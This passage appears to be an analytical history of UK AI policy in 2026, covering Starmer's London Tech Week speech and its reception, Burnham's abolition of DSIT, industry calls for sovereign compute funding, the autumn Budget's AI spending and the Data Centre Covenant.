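By early June the Iran war was also straining the relationship, because Starmer was limiting Britain's part in it. Martin (2026), in *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick*, reported that many people were asking what would happen if an irritated Trump cut off British access to American technology, though few thought it likely. The withdrawal of Fable 5 soon made this seem less far-fetched, but it came too late to influence the speech.

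Trump probably doesn't explain everything. Ministers had promised in November 2025 to buy British AI chips, a month before he suspended the deal, and Kendall was still committed to that deal in April. The quarrels with him probably gave an existing policy more urgency and a more prominent name.

They may also have made it easier for Starmer to threaten companies. PYMNTS reports that Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules particularly annoyed the Americans. A new law aimed at Apple and Google might have endangered the deal before it was suspended, but afterwards Starmer had less to lose. This is conjecture, and the American government could still retaliate. When Britain announced its social media ban later in June, the US embassy warned that the rules would burden American firms, according to Chatham House.

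Voters' worries certainly influenced the speech, because Starmer spent a good part of it on them. But he was just as aware of them in June 2025, when, according to Tech.eu, he admitted that he had to convince a "sceptical" public. They can explain the change only if they had since grown or come to matter more to him. Chatham House saw signs in July that concern about foreign control of technology was reaching the public, though it gave no figures. Labour's losses in May plausibly made him take voters' worries more seriously.

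Starmer's weakness in the Labour Party explains the style of the speech better than it explains the policies. The chip promise was made in November, months before the May elections, and Kendall announced the hardware plan nine days before them. But Starmer used "choose" or "choice" 12 times in the 2026 speech, and not once at the 2025 conference. Four weeks before the 2026 speech, he had defended his leadership in a speech with the refrain "the Labour choice". He or his speechwriters probably carried the theme over, but any suggestion that he hoped a speech about AI would help save his job is conjecture.

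Starmer also needed something new to announce. In April Kendall had promised to launch the hardware plan at London Tech Week, so the chips were always going to feature. TLT's *UK tech sovereignty* (2026) says the conference's theme that year was "sovereignty", and the organisers listed it among their priorities, so avoiding the word would have made him stand out more. He could hardly announce the £1 billion for compute again, but a purchase of "sovereign" chips, probably paid for from the same money, gave him a new headline. The timetable and the theme are on record, but it is only an inference that he chose the label partly to have something new to announce.

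By the time of Starmer's 2026 speech, Kendall had replaced Kyle as technology secretary. At the 2025 conference Kyle had warned that caution "slides into complacency" and urged the audience to take risks. Kendall put more weight on who held power over the technology. In *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* (Kendall, 2026), her first on AI as technology secretary, she called AI the engine of "economic power and of hard power", and the day after Starmer's speech she called for an "active, more muscular state". Starmer may have picked up some of this from her, but he could just as well have influenced her, since he had been asking for active government since March 2025 and she said the argument about dependence was his.

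## Reception, and AI policy under Andy Burnham

Most reactions to Starmer's speech addressed particular announcements, and few judged its argument as a whole. Six weeks later he was out of office. Burnham kept much of Starmer's AI policy but broke up the department that ran it, and by November he was talking about AI mainly as something governments might lose control of.

### The reaction in June

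Press reports focused on different parts of the speech. In City AM, a London business newspaper, one article reported Starmer's three options, and another treated the hardware money as a bet on what the paper called "Britain's AI chip race". The next morning, Koopman concentrated on Starmer's warning to technology companies and the widely expected social media ban. The Independent, a national newspaper, had led its preview with the jobs tool.

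Russ Shaw, founder of the industry network Tech London Advocates, gave one of the few verdicts on the whole speech. In *London Tech Week day one*, Shaw (2026) wrote approvingly that Starmer had set the tone for the day with a vision of inclusive growth. He thought the ambition was to get AI used across the economy as well as to invent it. That describes the day better than it describes the speech, because Starmer said little about businesses adopting AI and Kendall announced the money for it.

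Adam French made the harshest criticism, accusing the conference as a whole of complacency. Koopman reported that French also thought Britain talked about its technology industry too negatively, so he was not asking politicians to be gloomier.

Charities and companies mostly responded to the parts of the speech that concerned them. Child-protection groups, for example, welcomed the demand for controls on phones, but that doesn't show what they thought of the chip purchase. Opposition parties seem to have said little about the speech, perhaps because Starmer's leadership was easier to attack that week.

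### Did AI need the public's consent?

Starmer cited no evidence for his claim that the public would consent to AI only if people saw benefits in their communities, but an earlier survey supports part of what he said. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, and the Alan Turing Institute questioned 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 and published the results in March 2025 as *How do people feel about AI?* When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulation, up from 62% in the previous survey. And 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that risked serious harm.

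These people wanted somebody in charge of the technology, which is not quite what Starmer offered. He talked about investment and jobs, and his only proposal for a new law concerned nude images on children's phones. When he spoke, ministers had no general power to stop a developer releasing a dangerous model. The survey was about 18 months old by then. These questions were also about rules, so the answers cannot show whether a new data centre would win a town's support.

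Local campaigns are better evidence on that point, though campaigners are not a cross-section of the public. Starmer had named Lanarkshire, in Scotland, as one of his success stories. Alexander (2026) reports in *'Completely lacking in teeth'* that Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a conservation charity, is coordinating campaigns against data centres across Scotland. Some communities evidently did not see the benefits, or did not think they outweighed the drawbacks.

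### From Starmer to Burnham

Burnham won the Makerfield by-election on 18 June. Starmer announced on 22 June that he would resign, and Burnham became prime minister on 20 July.

AI played almost no part in Starmer's fall. Labour had lost heavily in the May elections, and scores of its MPs wanted a new leader. The closest link to AI was the resignation of Jess Phillips, a minister who cited his indecision over children's phones as one of her reasons. But her complaint was about child protection, and AI was relevant only as the software that would block the pictures. There is no sign that the speech drew attention away from his leadership, if Downing Street hoped it would.

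### The end of DSIT

Burnham's stated priorities were the cost of living, more power for the regions and social care funding. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) contrasts these with Starmer's focus on growth, which he had repeatedly said would rely partly on AI. Yet one of Burnham's first acts was to abolish DSIT, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had created in 2023.

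Both of Starmer's technology secretaries lost their jobs. Kendall left the government, and Burnham sacked Peter Kyle as business secretary. Jonathan Reynolds returned to that post, with science added to it (Jones, 2026, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*). The table, based on the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) and Ball's account, shows where DSIT's main work on AI and digital policy went.

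| Department | Work it took over |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | AI strategy, AI in the public sector, the AI Security Institute |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Science, support for innovative firms, AI adoption in the wider economy |
| Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Online safety, telecoms, the Government Digital Service, the Incubator for AI |

Burnham promoted Kanishka Narayan, who had handled AI as a junior minister under Starmer. *Narayan appointed UK's first Minister for AI* (Sencicle, 2026) describes his new post as a dedicated ministerial role. He would attend Cabinet without being a full member. Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce and appointed an AI adviser, both in a new office serving the prime minister and Cabinet.

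The tech industry objected to Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT before the decision was final. Ingham (2026) reported the backlash on the morning of 20 July in *Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt*. Two days later, peers used an urgent question to press ministers on funding and strategy, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026). Companies had reason to be tired of reorganisations. UKTN's *How will UK tech remember Keir Starmer?* points out that building a globally competitive company takes years, and that the industry had dealt with six prime ministers in a decade.

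Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, listed DSIT's own failings as low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress, and thought the department too heavily influenced by American technology companies. Ball's main worry was that Burnham had spread AI policy so thinly that nobody could grasp it. It was unclear how much of the policy Narayan would run.

Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Ball that she expected technology policy to recede while the culture department worked on online safety and Reynolds looked for foreign investment. She was right about online safety, on which Nandy promised a law covering phones in September. AI did not recede, perhaps partly because the AI Security Institute now sat in the prime minister's own part of government. By November the institute was writing to him directly about the risks.

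Burnham's ministers went ahead with most of what Starmer had announced, including the chip contracts, the planning tools and the demands on Apple and Google. The policy they most clearly dropped was digital ID, which Starmer had already made voluntary. Burnham said the money saved would help pay for a tax cut on electricity bills. Darren Jones, the former minister, then revealed that nobody had costed the scheme, so it is hard to say how much dropping it would save.

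### The call for £20 billion

On 28 September, technology executives asked Burnham and Narayan for a far larger programme than anything Starmer had announced. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that they wanted more than £20 billion over five years for computing power, data centres, energy and public procurement. That is at least £4 billion a year, more than three times the total value of the AI Hardware Plan.

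Cosine, the British AI lab training the Lumen Sovereign model, organised the letter. Its signatories included senior figures from BT, Kainos, Leonardo, Telefónica Tech, HPE and Sopra Steria. They argued that countries without their own computing power and models would depend on decisions made elsewhere. The loss of Fable 5 in June had made this easy to believe. But Cosine would gain directly if the government backed British models, as the letter proposed. Four of the six firms also have foreign parent companies (Italian, Spanish, American and French), which suggests that the industry uses the word "sovereign" loosely.

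Two of their requests would cost very little. The signatories wanted the government to publish a Sovereign AI Capability Plan within 90 days (by 27 December 2026, counting from the letter) and to ensure that critical infrastructure never relied on a single AI model. The government does not appear to have answered the letter publicly, and in early December it had shown no sign of publishing such a plan.

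The nearest thing to a reply was the Budget of 28 October. The chancellor, John Healey, announced more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, according to Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*. Four days earlier, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) had set out most of the large items:

- £165 million to detect and prepare for biological threats, including £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab
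- an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents in the country's cyber defences
- an extra £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund

The first four total £415 million, about seven times the £60 million in new money for the Sovereign AI Fund. That £60 million is 0.3% of what the executives had asked for. Healey added money for chip design in Edinburgh, but the Budget was mostly about security.

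It also shows how hard it is to do without American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is putting into the lab itself. This is a good deal for the Treasury. But Washington switched off Anthropic's best models in June, and losing access to a model would be serious for a laboratory watching for epidemics.

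### The Data Centre Covenant

On Budget day, ministers responded to the growing local opposition by publishing HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), which says Britain will get the computing power it needs only "if communities can see the benefits of development". Starmer had said something very similar about consent in June, but now there was a policy to go with it.

The government wants 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030. The Covenant contains five tests for developers:

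1. Pay a fair share of energy costs, so that households do not pick up the bill.
2. Invest in the local area.
3. Meet high environmental standards. A new site's total electricity use should be no more than 1.3 times what its computing equipment uses, and waste heat should go to nearby buildings where practical.
4. Create lasting jobs and apprenticeships, and favour British suppliers and AI hardware.
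5. Strengthen Britain's security.

The government encourages all data centres to meet these tests, but requires it only of "strategic" ones that want extra help from the state. The developer of a strategic site must agree a Local Benefit Plan with the community, to pay for things like parks, transport and town centres. This is in addition to the payments planning law already requires. The government asks for "substantial" investment linked to the size of the project but sets no minimum.

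In return, Alexander reports, a "ministerial control centre" will help with planning permission and electricity. It can reserve grid connections for these sites and let them generate their own power until they are connected.

Collins (2026), in *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*, saw the idea as proof that anger at developers can get results. The scheme is voluntary, so "forcing" is too strong, but the anger does seem to have had some effect. Woollacott (2026), in *Data Centre Covenant*, described the package as an attempt to build more data centres while keeping residents' support, and asked whether it would make much difference.

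Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland thinks it won't. She told Alexander that the Covenant was "completely lacking in teeth" and that Britain was "rolling out the red carpet" while other countries cracked down. She is right that a developer who ignores it and asks for no help faces no penalty, but she underrates the incentive. Many of these projects are waiting for electricity, as in Lanarkshire, so a reserved grid connection could be worth far more to a developer than a few million pounds for a park. The Covenant will probably influence the biggest sites and make little difference to those that can manage without help.

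The climate objection is harder to answer. Data centres used 23% of Ireland's electricity in 2025, up from about 15% some years earlier, and an Irish opposition politician told Alexander that data centres had used up all the renewable power added since 2017. When the grid around Dublin could not supply more of them, operators turned to gas turbines. Developers of several British projects are considering gas turbines too, and the promise to allow on-site generation could encourage others. The government says it expects data centres to use clean power, with exceptions "only in extremely limited circumstances".

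The target is demanding. Britain's grid operator, NESO, told Alexander that in its long-term scenarios data centres could account for 4 to 6 gigawatts of connected capacity by 2030. Ministers want 6 gigawatts from AI data centres alone.

### What became of Starmer's three themes

Burnham's ministers still talk about growth, but they tie it more closely to particular places. Burnham opened a second prime ministerial office in Manchester, No.10 North, and moved local growth policy there from the Treasury and the housing ministry. The Cabinet Office called the new office the engine room of "good growth in every postcode". When the Treasury announced an AI centre of excellence in Manchester, it also said that people would feel the benefits of AI "in every postcode". Starmer treated Warrington as a place that received investment, while Burnham also wants more decisions made outside London, although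 AI strategy itself went to the Cabinet Office.

The policy on sovereignty changed little under Burnham. Ministers wrote in the Covenant that the NHS, defence and other critical services could not rely entirely on computers overseas. But they counted data centres in Britain towards the goal without saying that Britain had to control them, so the weakness in Starmer's version remains. They also adapted his boast that Britain was the third largest technology economy, calling the country the third largest "AI market" instead.

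Burnham himself has given public-service reform the least attention. The Cabinet Office took charge of AI adoption across the civil service and called it urgent. But the Government Digital Service, which did its best work with the Cabinet Office's authority behind it, went to the culture department. Ball considers that department politically weak, which could make it harder to get other ministries to change how they work.

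The biggest difference is Burnham's emphasis on who should make decisions about AI, a theme that Starmer left out. On 22 September Burnham told the United Nations that these decisions "must be taken by elected governments who serve working people". He compared the task to the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed common principles through the G20 and then applied them at home (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Anthropic had recently declined to let the AI Security Institute test its latest model before release, which showed how much the institute depended on companies' goodwill.

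Burnham's ministers differed in how worried they sounded. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, called the threat "daunting" six days after Burnham's speech. On 1 October Narayan complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Starmer had also proposed a third path between two extremes, but Narayan's extremes were closer to views that people actually hold.

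By the end of November Burnham's position was closer to Miliband's. A cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and he told MPs that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that Narayan then advised people to open a second bank account in case of further attacks. Burnham also warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

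*Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to accept. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must stay out of the hands of bad actors. This is more than Starmer said about which guardrails he would keep, but these are aims that each country would still have to turn into rules.

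Burnham hopes to agree them as a "Manchester Compact" when he hosts the G20 summit in November 2027. The United States will be the hardest country to persuade, and a compact without it would not bind the government with the most power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Hours before Burnham spoke at the United Nations, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said America would "encourage it, not rein it in".
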